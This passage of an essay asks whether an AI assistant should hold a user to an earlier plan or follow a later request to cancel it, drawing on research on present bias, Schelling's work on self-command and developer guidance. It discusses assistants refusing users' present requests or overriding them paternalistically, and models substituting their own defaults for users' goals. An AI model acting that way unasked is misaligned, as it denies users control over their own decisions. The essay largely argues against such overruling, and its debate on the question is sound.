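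The scores could also depend on how the researchers worded a policy. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini backed higher tariffs in 97 per cent of votes, but it also backed low tariffs in 100 per cent. Fulay and colleagues suspect that this small model wasn't capable enough to produce reliable scores.

An assistant that weighs a user's long-term interests could make the same mistake with the Monday report. Suppose the user no longer wants the promotion the report would have helped them get. A delegate that knows this cancels the report. A trustee that assumes careers matter in the long run still counts the benefit as 8 and tells the user to write it. The trustee has replaced the user's goal with its own rather than correcting any present bias, much as some people do when they remove impatient options from someone else's menu.

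### Do models adapt to the user's own patience?

These studies show that models respond to some of what users write. In the financial study, prompts that mentioned hardship led to recommended saving rates about 10 percentage points lower, while prompts that mentioned the state of the economy, usually worries about inflation or recession, led to rates about 4 points higher. But hardship and the economy are part of a user's circumstances, and two people in the same circumstances can differ in how much they care about the distant future. None of the studies measured how patient real users were and then checked whether a model's advice changed to match.

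Mazyaki and colleagues come closer, because they told models directly whether to favour the present or the future, but only two of the 12 adjusted strongly. None of the models gave different answers for people in Iran, Europe and the United States, which the researchers count as a failure to personalise. That may be better, because a user's country is weak evidence of their patience, and an assistant that used it would be basing its advice on a stereotype.

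The harm from failing to adapt depends on the length of the delay. An annual factor of 1.034 is about 1.0001 a day, which makes no difference to a report whose benefit comes tomorrow. But suppose a user has no present bias and an annual δ of 0.97, so that enjoyment 30 years away counts for 0.4 times as much as enjoyment today. Advice based on a factor of 1.034 would count it 2.7 times as much as enjoyment today, nearly seven times the user's own weight. This user would disagree with the advice on a Sunday as much as on a payday, so an assistant couldn't defend it as support for their earlier plan.

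A good test would use pairs of users with the same income, savings and spending. One has always meant to save more but gives in on payday, while the other wants, on reflection, to spend more while young. An assistant that adapts only to their spending records will give both the same advice. Someone who accepts the long-run criterion would want the assistant to follow the second user's long-run discount factor (δ) but not the first user's present bias (β). Someone who thinks people are entitled to their present preferences might want it to follow both.

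An assistant can give useful advice without guessing a user's δ. It could show what saving 10, 15 or 20 per cent would leave to spend each month now and at 70, and let the user pick well before payday.

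## Whether there is a true long-run self to serve

Letting a user choose a savings rate well before payday avoids guessing their δ, but it still gives the decision to an earlier self. Economists who use the long-run criterion also give the decision to an earlier self, because they judge a person's choices as if β were 1. By that standard, the Monday report is worth 8 − 6 = 2 and the user should write it, whatever they ask for on Monday evening. Critics of the criterion doubt that there is a long-run self to serve.

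### The case for the long-run criterion

O'Donoghue and Rabin describe the long-run view as how a fully informed person would now want to behave later. On Monday, the user holds that view about every evening except tonight. They value writing tonight's report at −0.4 but next Monday's at 1.4, and next week they will value writing the following Monday's at 1.4 too. If each Monday's self could decide only for later Mondays, they would all choose writing.

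The weight that β gives to the present also fits badly with how people treat the rest of their lives. O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate that someone who cared 1 per cent less about each day than the day before would give a day a year from now only 2.6 per cent of today's weight. Hardly anyone plans like that. If a user who gives Tuesday 0.7 times the weight of Monday kept discounting at that rate, the following Monday would count for only 0.08. Their impatience on Monday evening can't be their general attitude to the future, and a defender of the criterion will call it a distortion. But the calculation rules out only steady impatience, and people might still have good reason to give the present a special weight.

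Some early work on present bias used a Pareto criterion, which counts an outcome as better only if none of the person's successive selves would object. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that this often gives the same answer as the long-run criterion. For example, the naive library borrower could have paid $10 today but ends up paying $25 in two weeks. Today's self would rather pay the $10, and the later selves would rather owe nothing, so an assistant that gets the borrower to pay today doesn't have to choose between them.

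Writing the Monday report is worth 1.4 to Sunday's self and −0.4 to Monday's, so the two selves disagree about whether to write it. The Pareto criterion can't settle that disagreement, and the long-run criterion settles it only by overruling Monday's view.

People's willingness to pay for restraint might show which self they identify with. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against reading every apparent commitment that way. Someone who keeps buying small packets of snacks may be limiting how much they eat, or may wrongly expect each time that they won't want much.

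Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, raise a more basic objection. People must choose a commitment device before the temptation arrives, so the forward-looking self always makes the choice. Treating that choice as proof that the forward-looking self is right is therefore circular.

In the report example, Sunday's user would give at most 1.4 units to make cancelling impossible, and Monday's user would give at most 0.4 to make it possible again. Even if these amounts are comparable, we can't settle the matter by picking the larger one. If the report took 7.5 units of effort, the order would reverse, with Sunday's user giving at most 0.35 to make cancelling impossible and Monday's giving at most 1.9 to make it possible again.

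The objection applies when an assistant restrains users who haven't asked for it, on the grounds that other people pay for restraint, but not when it honours a commitment that a user has asked for.

### What makes beta the error?

Bernheim and Taubinsky give the example of Norma, who plans to have salad for lunch but orders pizza at lunchtime. The usual account is that she really prefers salad and that β distorts her choice. The same formula also fits an account in which she really prefers pizza and her plan is the mistake, because she is happiest living in the moment and overthinks things when she plans ahead.

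The Monday report example has the same two possible explanations. The user may value the report correctly on Sunday and lose sight of its benefits on Monday, or they may know on Monday how much a free evening matters and fail to appreciate it on Sunday. Both explanations use β = 0.7 and predict the same behaviour.

*Overcompensating for Present Bias* (Bayer, 2025), which has not been peer reviewed, shows how much the apparent benefit of correcting impatience depends on which preferences define welfare. Bayer defines a person's welfare by their impatient preferences and finds that correcting the impatience lowers welfare by about 3.9 per cent when β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9. Some loss was inevitable, because any change in behaviour looks harmful if we measure welfare by the preferences that produced the behaviour. Defining welfare with β set to 1 would also guarantee the result, by making the correction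 look beneficial. Bayer's formula also applies β again for each further period of delay, which makes the person steadily impatient instead of present-biased.

Bernheim and Taubinsky prefer the term "present focus" to "present bias" to avoid assuming that favoring the present is a mistake. Ericson and Laibson likewise use "present-focused preferences" for a broad class of preferences that need not involve time inconsistency or any wish for commitment.

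Many economists favour the patient account, and Bernheim and Taubinsky suspect some of them of "type-A paternalism", in which successful workaholics impose their own values on everybody else. They note that many cultures prize living in the moment, and repeat the saying that nobody on their deathbed regrets spending too little time at the office. A saying is poor evidence, and regret felt decades later can also be mistaken. But the suspicion applies as much to AI developers as to economists, particularly since language models asked to judge people's long-term interests tend to apply their own defaults.

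An assistant can't discover what a user truly wants by estimating their present-bias parameter, β. The estimate measures how far their choices on Monday differ from the plans they made on Sunday, and it would be the same if the plans were the mistake.

### A rational agent inside a faulty shell

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, think the problem extends well beyond present bias. They argue that behavioural economists who correct people's choices treat each person as a rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell. Because of the shell, the agent gets poor information, its calculations contain mistakes and its decisions aren't carried out. The economist then has to work out what the inner agent would have chosen, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification.

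One of their examples is the gap between what owners want for a coffee mug and what other people think it is worth. In one experiment, the medians were $7.12 and $3.12. Psychologists can explain the gap, since losing something affects people more than gaining it, but we can't tell from that explanation whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Even a person with no such failings might not have a single correct ranking. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but he cannot calculate how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. If his reasoning does not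 settle that, he can follow his inclination, as Joe does, and take whichever is more prominent without making an error.

If a fully rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap by inventing a preference, perhaps arbitrarily. It would be odd to say that Joe had held this invented preference all along.

The same test helps little with the Monday report. Better information and arithmetic would change nothing, because the user already knows that the report takes 6 units of effort and brings 8 of benefit. We can't say what more self-control would change until we decide which judgement it should enforce. The user writes the report if self-control means carrying out Sunday's judgement, but may rest if it means acting on what they think on Monday, when a free evening may seem worth more.

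Infante and colleagues make a related point about risk. Many people treat a rise in the chance of a prize from 99 to 100 per cent as larger than a rise from 10 to 11 per cent. An economist can describe them as if they had misjudged the probabilities, but people who have just been told the odds could repeat them correctly. In the same way, a user with β = 0.7 acts on Monday as if the report would bring 5.6 units of benefit, but would say 8 if the assistant asked.

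Some economists identify the inner agent with "System 2", the slow, reflective part of thinking that psychologists contrast with fast, automatic judgement. Infante and colleagues reply that reflection evolved after the automatic system and seems mainly to help it when it gets into difficulty. We have no reason to assume that reflection could produce a complete set of consistent preferences on its own.

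Under their critique, a request can still be mistaken. They accept that a customer who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake, because there is an objective standard for comparing identical goods. A user who cancels the report because they misread the deadline has made the same kind of mistake, and an assistant can correct them without a theory of the self.

The critique also leaves a modest use for the long-run criterion. Infante and colleagues allow that someone who has to act for a client with inconsistent preferences may "regularise" those preferences, or tidy them into a usable model. They compare this to a researcher who has to record one home for a person with two addresses. On those terms, a developer could set β to 1 as a working assumption.

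### Hausman's defence

Hausman answered that we can infer what matters to a person without assuming an inner agent. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) reports his example of Joe, who cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. We can reasonably conclude that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets, and he can tell us if we are wrong.

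If a user has talked about a promotion for a year and has regretted every report they cancelled, an assistant can conclude that they want tonight's report written without relying on strange metaphysics. People make the same kind of inference about their friends all the time, and the assistant could be wrong only in the way a friend could be.

Infante and colleagues respond by adding detail to Joe's story. He cares about his health, but he also enjoys small pleasures and thinks people can be too rigid about resolutions. In the cafeteria he has to decide whether to be firm or spontaneous that day, and a general concern for health doesn't settle that. Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted having to eat fruit if he hadn't brought enough money for cake. If we asked Joe which setting brings out his true self, his answer would probably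 depend on where he was when we asked.

That reply is convincing if Joe endorses his choice of cake as he makes it, but less convincing for someone who doesn't endorse their own choice. Suppose the user writes on Monday evening, "Cancel it. I know I should be doing this and I'll hate myself tomorrow." They prefer the evening off, but they still agree with their Sunday judgment about which choice is better, so Hausman's inference rests on evidence from both days. If they write instead, "I've been overdoing it and I need a night off," their Monday judgment conflicts with their Sunday one, and the assistant can't settle the conflict by giving the Sunday judgment extra weight.

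*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence, which doesn't need an inner reasoner because it relies on structural rationality, or whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how the person reasons. But a user can be coherent either by planning to write and then writing, or by never planning to write and taking the evening off, so coherence alone gives no reason to favour the plan.

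### Counting only rankings that never reverse

A different response is to stop looking for true preferences. As Bernheim explains, the approach he developed with Antonio Rangel in 2009 defines welfare directly in terms of choice. An analyst first decides which of a person's choices deserve deference, then counts x as better than y only if, among those choices, the person never picks y when x is available. If the choices conflict, neither option counts as better.

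The table applies this to the Monday report, with a benefit of 8 and β = 0.7, for different amounts of effort.

| Choices that count | Writing is better if effort is | Resting is better if effort is | Result with effort of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's and Monday's | below 5.6 | above 8 | No ranking |
| Sunday's only | below 8 | above 8 | Write |
| Monday's only | below 5.6 | above 5.6 | Rest |

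When both days count, the criterion gives no ranking for any effort between 5.6 and 8. Those are exactly the cases in which the user plans to write and then asks to cancel, so the criterion can't resolve any of the conflicts an assistant would face.

It can still measure the size of the disagreement. If writing brought an extra 0.6 units of benefit on Tuesday, the user would choose to write on both days, because on Monday 0.7 × 8.6 = 6.02 is just over 6. If resting brought more than 2 units on Tuesday, they would choose to rest on both days. Writing the report is therefore worth between −0.57 and 2 units of Tuesday's benefit. Bernheim and Taubinsky regard such ranges as an honest statement of what a person's choices reveal.

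To decide which self to serve, somebody has to exclude one day's choices. Bernheim and Taubinsky allow this if the person chooses differently in some other situation, and if one of the two choices rests on a misunderstanding of the options or their consequences that the available information would have corrected. Monday's request meets the first condition but not the second, because the user knows what the report requires and what they gain from it.

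The request is weak-willed only if Sunday's aim is the right one, so excluding it as weak-willed assumes what is in dispute.

Independent evidence can sometimes justify disregarding some of a person's choices. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that learns to predict rewards, so drug-related cues make an addict expect more from the drug than it will deliver. That is a reason to disregard choices the addict makes when those cues are present. Bernheim and Taubinsky stress that this reasoning doesn't extend to ordinary impatience, where they find little general evidence of misunderstanding.

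Projection bias is a better candidate, because a person who shops while hungry does mispredict what they will want. But a test that excludes preferences based on such errors can also exclude a plan, since someone who plans on a restful Sunday may badly underestimate how hard it is to write after a day at the office.

Infante and colleagues see excluding suspect choices as another way of purifying preferences. They are partly right, but they attack the assumption that the remaining choices will agree, which Bernheim and Rangel don't make. Under the Bernheim-Rangel approach, an assistant may side with the planner when it has evidence that the user misunderstands something on Monday, but a β below 1 isn't such evidence.

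### Why be consistent?

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), doubt that people need to meet economists' standards of consistency. On their view, reasonable people can have conflicting wishes, and may learn what they want by living with the conflict for a while. A standard of consistency also doesn't determine which wish should give way, since the user could become consistent either by writing on Mondays or by no longer promising Monday reports.

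This argument weakens the case for siding with the plan just to make the user consistent. It is less persuasive when inconsistency leaves a person worse off by every standard they hold. The library borrower gains nothing from the delay, and someone who works on a project for one evening and then abandons it gains nothing from the work. An assistant can help them avoid those losses without deciding which self is the true one.

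Sugden proposes giving up preferences as the standard. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that it is in people's interest to have more opportunities to get whatever they may turn out to want, even if their wants change from day to day. He pictures a person who treats past, present and future choices as their own and takes responsibility for them. On his view, a user who makes a plan on Sunday and drops it on Monday has changed course and is responsible for the result, and neither self has wronged them.

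Infante and colleagues also question whom welfare economics is supposed to advise. Economists usually address an imaginary benevolent planner. Infante and colleagues suggest thinking of citizens as principals and public officials as their agents. Citizens may know that their choices depend on context and still want their agents to respect those choices. This model fits an AI assistant better than a government, because the user actually gives the assistant its instructions.

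Sugden's view is a strong reason for an assistant not to block a cancellation unasked, since blocking it takes away an opportunity the user wants to use. The view gives less guidance when the user asked for the block on Sunday, because being able to bind oneself is also an opportunity, and it conflicts with being able to cancel. Some people also prefer fewer options, as many of Toussaert's participants did.

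An assistant also can't stay neutral by offering both options. Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria director has to put some food at the front of the counter, and an assistant has to word Monday's reminder somehow. If the order or wording changes what the user picks, the assistant can't use a rule that counts opportunities to decide how to write the message.

### When the assistant chooses the time for reflection

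An assistant could ask users which of their preferences should take priority. A user might say, "My plans should outrank what I ask for in the moment." This is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. If users have settled on such a meta-preference, an assistant could put their plans ahead of their momentary requests on the users' own authority.

Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goals, argues against relying on a person's considered view in *Humans are not agents*. He imagines a person who doesn't want to live beyond a hundred, but will want, every year, to live another year. A helper who keeps this person's diary has to book a meeting with one of two philosophers. One recommends following long-term preferences and the other short-term ones. Whichever the person meets first will convince them for good. The helper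 wants to follow the person's considered view, but the booking determines what that view will be.

The example also shows that an earlier wish doesn't always outweigh a later one. If a hundred-year-old now wanted another year of life, few people would insist on the earlier wish.

Assistants already have some of the helper's power, because the way they ask a question can change the answer, as it did when Keinan and Kivetz asked students about regret the next day or in ten years. An assistant that asks a user on Sunday afternoon whether plans should come first will probably get a yes, but it might get a no at nine on Monday evening. If it asks only on Sunday, it can't fairly claim that the user chose to put plans first, because the timing may have produced the answer. For the same reason, an assistant that asks only when the user wants to cancel can't fairly claim that the user chose to put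 the wishes of the moment first.

Armstrong's case is deliberately extreme because, unlike real users, the person can't avoid both philosophers, hear both sides or change their mind afterwards. If a user held a view before they had an assistant, or gives the same answer on Sunday and on Monday evening, the assistant's timing did much less to shape that view. If the Sunday and Monday answers differ, the user has no settled meta-preference yet, and the assistant shouldn't act as though they do.

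## Rules for siding with the plan or the request

A user with no settled view on whether plans should come first can still ask the assistant, at nine on Monday evening, to cancel the report. The assistant has to respond even if nobody can identify a true self behind the request. Friends, doctors and sailors faced the same problem long before AI assistants existed, and Thomas Schelling, the economist who coined "egonomics", gave two lectures on it.

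### What a helper owes to someone who changes their mind

*Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) starts with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith brings a red-hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab begs them not to. He understands the danger of leaving the wound open, and he speaks clearly until the iron touches him. They seal the wound anyway, and he later seems to bear them no grudge.

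Schelling first thought this was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. Then he wondered whether his thanks would prove anything, since he was in no danger of being burned when he imagined giving them. If he recovered, thanked everyone, and then heard that the other leg needed the same treatment, he might want to withdraw his thanks in case the sailors took them as permission. He concluded that he could not tell whether a life is worth an hour of extreme pain. He sided with the Ahab who wanted to live, but without weighing the pain against the life.

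Unlike Ahab, Schelling's surgical patient asks in advance to be ignored. The patient is allergic to anaesthetics and signs a request, before witnesses, that the operation continue however much they later plead for it to stop. Schelling expects the surgeons to carry on, and they are fairly safe in doing so, because by the time the patient can complain, the self who signed will be back in charge. But he also asks whether such a patient should be free to change their mind on discovering a pain they could not have imagined when they signed. That doubt is weaker for a user who has written thirty Monday reports and knows what the evening is like.

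In everyday cases, helpers tend to side with the earlier self. If a man asks his friends to stop him driving when he is drunk, they feel they owe it to the sober man who asked, and whom they will have to face the next day. Schelling admits that he may be biased towards the earlier self, because he writes only when he is awake and not when he would rather stay in bed. He is also less sure about people who give up on exercise or piano practice than about drunk drivers, because some who committed themselves to a programme might find it boring and regret the commitment. The Monday report is more like piano practice than drunk driving, so it is also less clear that the assistant should side with the earlier plan.

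### Five rules for Monday evening

The simplest rule is to follow the present request. The user knows more about tonight than the assistant, and an assistant that obeys can't impose its developer's idea of a good life. The rule suits people with unpredictable weeks and people who plan too much work. It fails the user with β = 0.7, who loses 2 units every Monday because the assistant makes cancelling effortless.

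The law gives obedience some support. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or financial adviser, has a legal duty of loyalty and care to the person they act for. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) distinguish an obedience model of that loyalty, in which the fiduciary follows directions, from a best-interests model, in which the fiduciary uses more discretion in serving the person. They prefer the second for AI systems because nobody can give a complex system complete instructions. That reason is weaker here, because "cancel the report" leaves out little except the wording of the message to the colleague.

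An assistant could instead follow the long-run plan whatever the user says on Monday. The best argument for this rule is that the user would choose the plan for every Monday except this one. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary AI might learn what a client values and then recommend what would suit a more patient person with the same values. For the report, it would infer the 6 units of effort and 8 of benefit, then advise as if the user had no present bias. But they would raise δ, the ordinary discount factor, so an assistant using the same method would press a consistently impatient user to write a report they never planned to write. They also propose only advice, whereas an assistant that enforced the plan would keep a parent working even when their child was sick.

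Few people need to be overruled that much when they haven't asked for it. Schelling's clearest case is a man freezing to death in the woods, too drowsy to feel the cold, who tells a passer-by to leave him alone. The passer-by is plainly right to ignore the request, because the cold has impaired the man's judgement and he will die if left alone. Neither is true of a user who wants an evening off.

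A third rule is to enforce only what the user explicitly committed to. The user said "refuse me" on Sunday, so the assistant refuses on the user's own authority. Schelling thinks full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself, and he finds it striking that the law accepts this only for promises to other people. In America, he says, a weight-loss camp can't legally hold a guest who asks to leave, even one who signed up in order to be held. The camp can, however, agree to give up its fee if the guest leaves early.

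He isn't sure the law is wrong. Someone who has bound themselves never to smoke may want a cigarette after learning they are dying. The "wrong" self may also be the first to make a commitment, as when someone who already works too much commits every Friday evening to work. He worries most about pressure from others. Once people can bind themselves, employers, courts and spouses can demand that they do, and an employer could easily require staff to switch on an assistant's "don't let me cancel" setting.

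This rule suits sophisticated users, who have lapsed often and know it, but does nothing for naive ones, who don't ask for help. It also makes it hard to tell when the user has released the assistant from its promise. The person who receives a promise can normally cancel it, but if the user says "I release you" on Monday, that could be a genuine release or the message they asked the assistant to ignore. For people who have had themselves locked up, Schelling suggests an inspection to find out why they are screaming. If they only want cigarettes, the contract stands. An assistant could similarly check the user's reason against the exceptions they listed on Sunday.

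The fourth rule is to add a delay or a question and then comply. Lawmakers rely heavily on delay. Schelling mentions second readings of bills and marriage licences issued only in the daytime, both of which stop an impetuous self that can't outlast the wait. This is probably the best of the five rules for midnight purchases and furious messages. It works badly for the report, which the user can write only on Monday evening. If the assistant holds the cancellation until morning, the report may still be unwritten and the colleague will find out later than necessary. A ten-minute wait avoids that, but the work will still be immediate and the benefit a day away.

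Finally, the assistant could inform the user and comply: "You planned this on Sunday and the client expects it tomorrow. Shall I still cancel?" If the user says yes, it cancels. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, gives the best reason for doing no more than this. People who reject a nudge (a prompt that leaves every option open) may have good reasons, and may know best how to live their own lives. The rule suits users who have forgotten something, and users the assistant doesn't know well. It often fails when present bias is strong, because the user already knows everything in the message and after a few weeks may press "yes" without reading it.

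### Helping people who lapse without burdening the rest

An assistant usually can't tell which kind of user it has, so it needs a rule that works reasonably well for every kind. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) proposed a standard for such rules, asymmetric paternalism, in *Regulation for Conservatives*. By this standard, a good rule greatly helps people who are making a mistake and does little harm to people who aren't. They applied it to retirement savings, consumer protection and family law, and argued that some existing regulations already met it.

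One of Benthall and Shekman's examples fits the standard well. An email provider may briefly keep deleted messages in case the user deleted them by accident. People who meant to delete a message hardly notice, and people who didn't can get it back. An assistant could similarly take the report off the calendar but keep the outline and the evening slot until ten o'clock, so that one tap restores both. A user who really has changed their mind loses nothing. Requiring everyone to write a paragraph justifying the cancellation fails the standard, because the parent with a feverish child has the least time to write it.

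Critics doubt that such rules stay mild. The introduction to a debate at Cato Unbound, an online magazine, lists the work of Camerer and colleagues among articles whose proposals run from mild to "downright intrusive". Even mild rules add up. If an assistant asks a ten-second question on each of 30 requests a day, the user spends five minutes a day answering, or about 30 hours a year. A designer who tests each question separately will find that it takes almost no time. The assistant should therefore ask only when the answer could change something important.

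### An illustration with numbers

Schelling points out that a helper who can't tell which request is authentic has to weigh two possible errors by how likely each is and how much harm it does. The example below weighs them for the report, using invented figures that are separate from the report's 6 units of effort and 8 of benefit.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that Monday's request reflects a real revision and a 0.7 chance that it is a lapse. If the assistant holds the user to the plan after a real revision, the user loses 10. If it yields to a lapse, the user loses 4. The user loses nothing in the other two cases.

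Holding loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average

Yielding loses 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average

The assistant should yield, even though the request is more likely to be a lapse than a real revision. It should hold only if the chance of a real revision is below 4/14, or about 0.29.

Now suppose the assistant can ask a question, at a loss to the user of 1 unit in time and annoyance. If the answer is always reliable, the total loss is 1, which is lower than under either alternative. But the user wants the evening off, so the answer may be unreliable. Suppose everyone who has really revised the plan says so, and some lapsing users also claim to have revised it. The assistant yields to both groups and holds only those who admit to a lapse to the plan. If half of the lapsing users claim a revision, the average loss is 1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 2.4, still lower than the 2.8 from yielding at once. If 80 per cent do, it is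 3.24, which is worse than not asking. Asking is worthwhile only if fewer than about 64 per cent of lapsing users claim a revision.

The choice between holding and yielding can also change with the circumstances.

| Change to the example | Average cost of holding | Average cost of yielding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Every cost is ten times as large | 30 | 28 |
| The client will accept the report on Wednesday, so yielding to a lapse costs only 1 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
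| The colleague loses 3 whenever no report arrives | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| The user asked on Sunday to be refused, and the chance of a real revision is 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

Higher stakes make asking more useful, but they don't change whether siding with the plan or the request is better. If the other losses are ten times as large and asking still loses 1, asking beats yielding unless more than 96 per cent of lapsing users claim a revision. If those losses are a tenth as large, the assistant should comply without asking, because yielding loses only 0.28.

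The case for yielding is much stronger if the user can put things right on Wednesday, and weaker if the request is irreversible. If the user had asked the assistant to delete the only draft, yielding to a lapse might cause a loss of 12, or 8.4 on average, so the assistant should at least keep a copy.

The colleague's loss strengthens the case for holding the user to the plan, but for the colleague's sake rather than the user's. Schelling warns that outsiders have their own stakes in how people behave, and he would himself like others to get their work done and not smoke near him. An assistant that pushes for the report because someone is waiting should say so, rather than tell the user it is for their own good. The colleague's interest can also favour yielding to the request. If the user won't write the report whatever the assistant does, refusing to send the message just leaves the colleague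 waiting.

An explicit commitment matters in this example because the user foresaw Monday's request and asked the assistant to discount it. The 0.15 chance of a real revision applies to an evening with no special reason to cancel. If the user's child has a fever and "a child is ill" is on their list of exceptions, the chance is close to 1 and the assistant should cancel at once.

The example also assumes that holding to the plan gets the report written. Advice is less likely to achieve that, but it also does less harm when it is wrong. Suppose a reminder causes a loss of 0.2 for every user and persuades a quarter of the lapsing users to write. Yielding to the rest adds a loss of 0.7 × 0.75 × 4 = 2.1. If the reminder also talks a tenth of the users with a real revision into working, that adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.3. The total loss is 2.6, so even a reminder that usually fails does slightly better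 than silent compliance. Refusing does worse than the example suggests if users can send the message from their own phones, because it annoys them and the report still isn't written. Acting without being asked requires the most confidence, because the user may have no chance to object, as when an assistant expects a cancellation and clears Monday evenings in advance.

The result depends on how losses are counted. Setting the loss from yielding to a lapse at 4 units treats the lapse purely as a mistake. Schelling thinks the search for the authentic self may be misconceived, because both selves can be authentic, and the helper must then deal fairly with two selves who need opposite things. Someone who accepts that would give Monday's relief some weight. If the relief is worth 1.5 units, the loss from yielding to a lapse falls to 2.5, and the average loss from yielding falls to 1.75, well below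 the loss from holding to the plan.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior". According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, part of an earlier version explains how a model should balance a user's autonomy against precautions to avoid facilitating harm or abuse. Cancelling a report hardly involves harm or abuse, so that balance gives a model no reason to refuse.

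OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on 18 August 2026 that touched the subject only indirectly. It added guidance on false or unsupported premises and a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on premises matters when a user claims on Monday that the deadline has moved but the calendar shows that it hasn't. The section on limits matters when an assistant agrees on Sunday to refuse on Monday, because it should tell the user if it may not remember the agreement.

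One could read OpenAI's concern for autonomy as a reason for a model to mention Sunday's plan to the user and then comply. That is an inference from a general principle, and the Spec is a statement of aims. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec "a north star" and presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. To test the report case, researchers would have to give a model both messages, once with the user asking on Sunday to be refused later and once without, and see what it does.

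In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly tells Claude to look past a user's immediate wishes to the goals behind them and to care about the user's long-term wellbeing, while respecting their right to make decisions about their own life. It accepts reliance on Claude that the user would endorse on reflection. For the Monday report, this also seems to favour giving a reminder and then complying, though what the user would endorse may depend on whether they reflect on Sunday afternoon or on Monday night.

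A Sunday instruction to refuse is harder to fit into either company's approach, because respect for the user's decisions supports both keeping the commitment and cancelling it. But on Sunday the user was deciding how the assistant should treat requests like Monday's, while on Monday they are deciding only about one evening. An assistant could reasonably follow the Sunday instruction for as long as the user said it should last, provided it never stops them from sending the message themselves.
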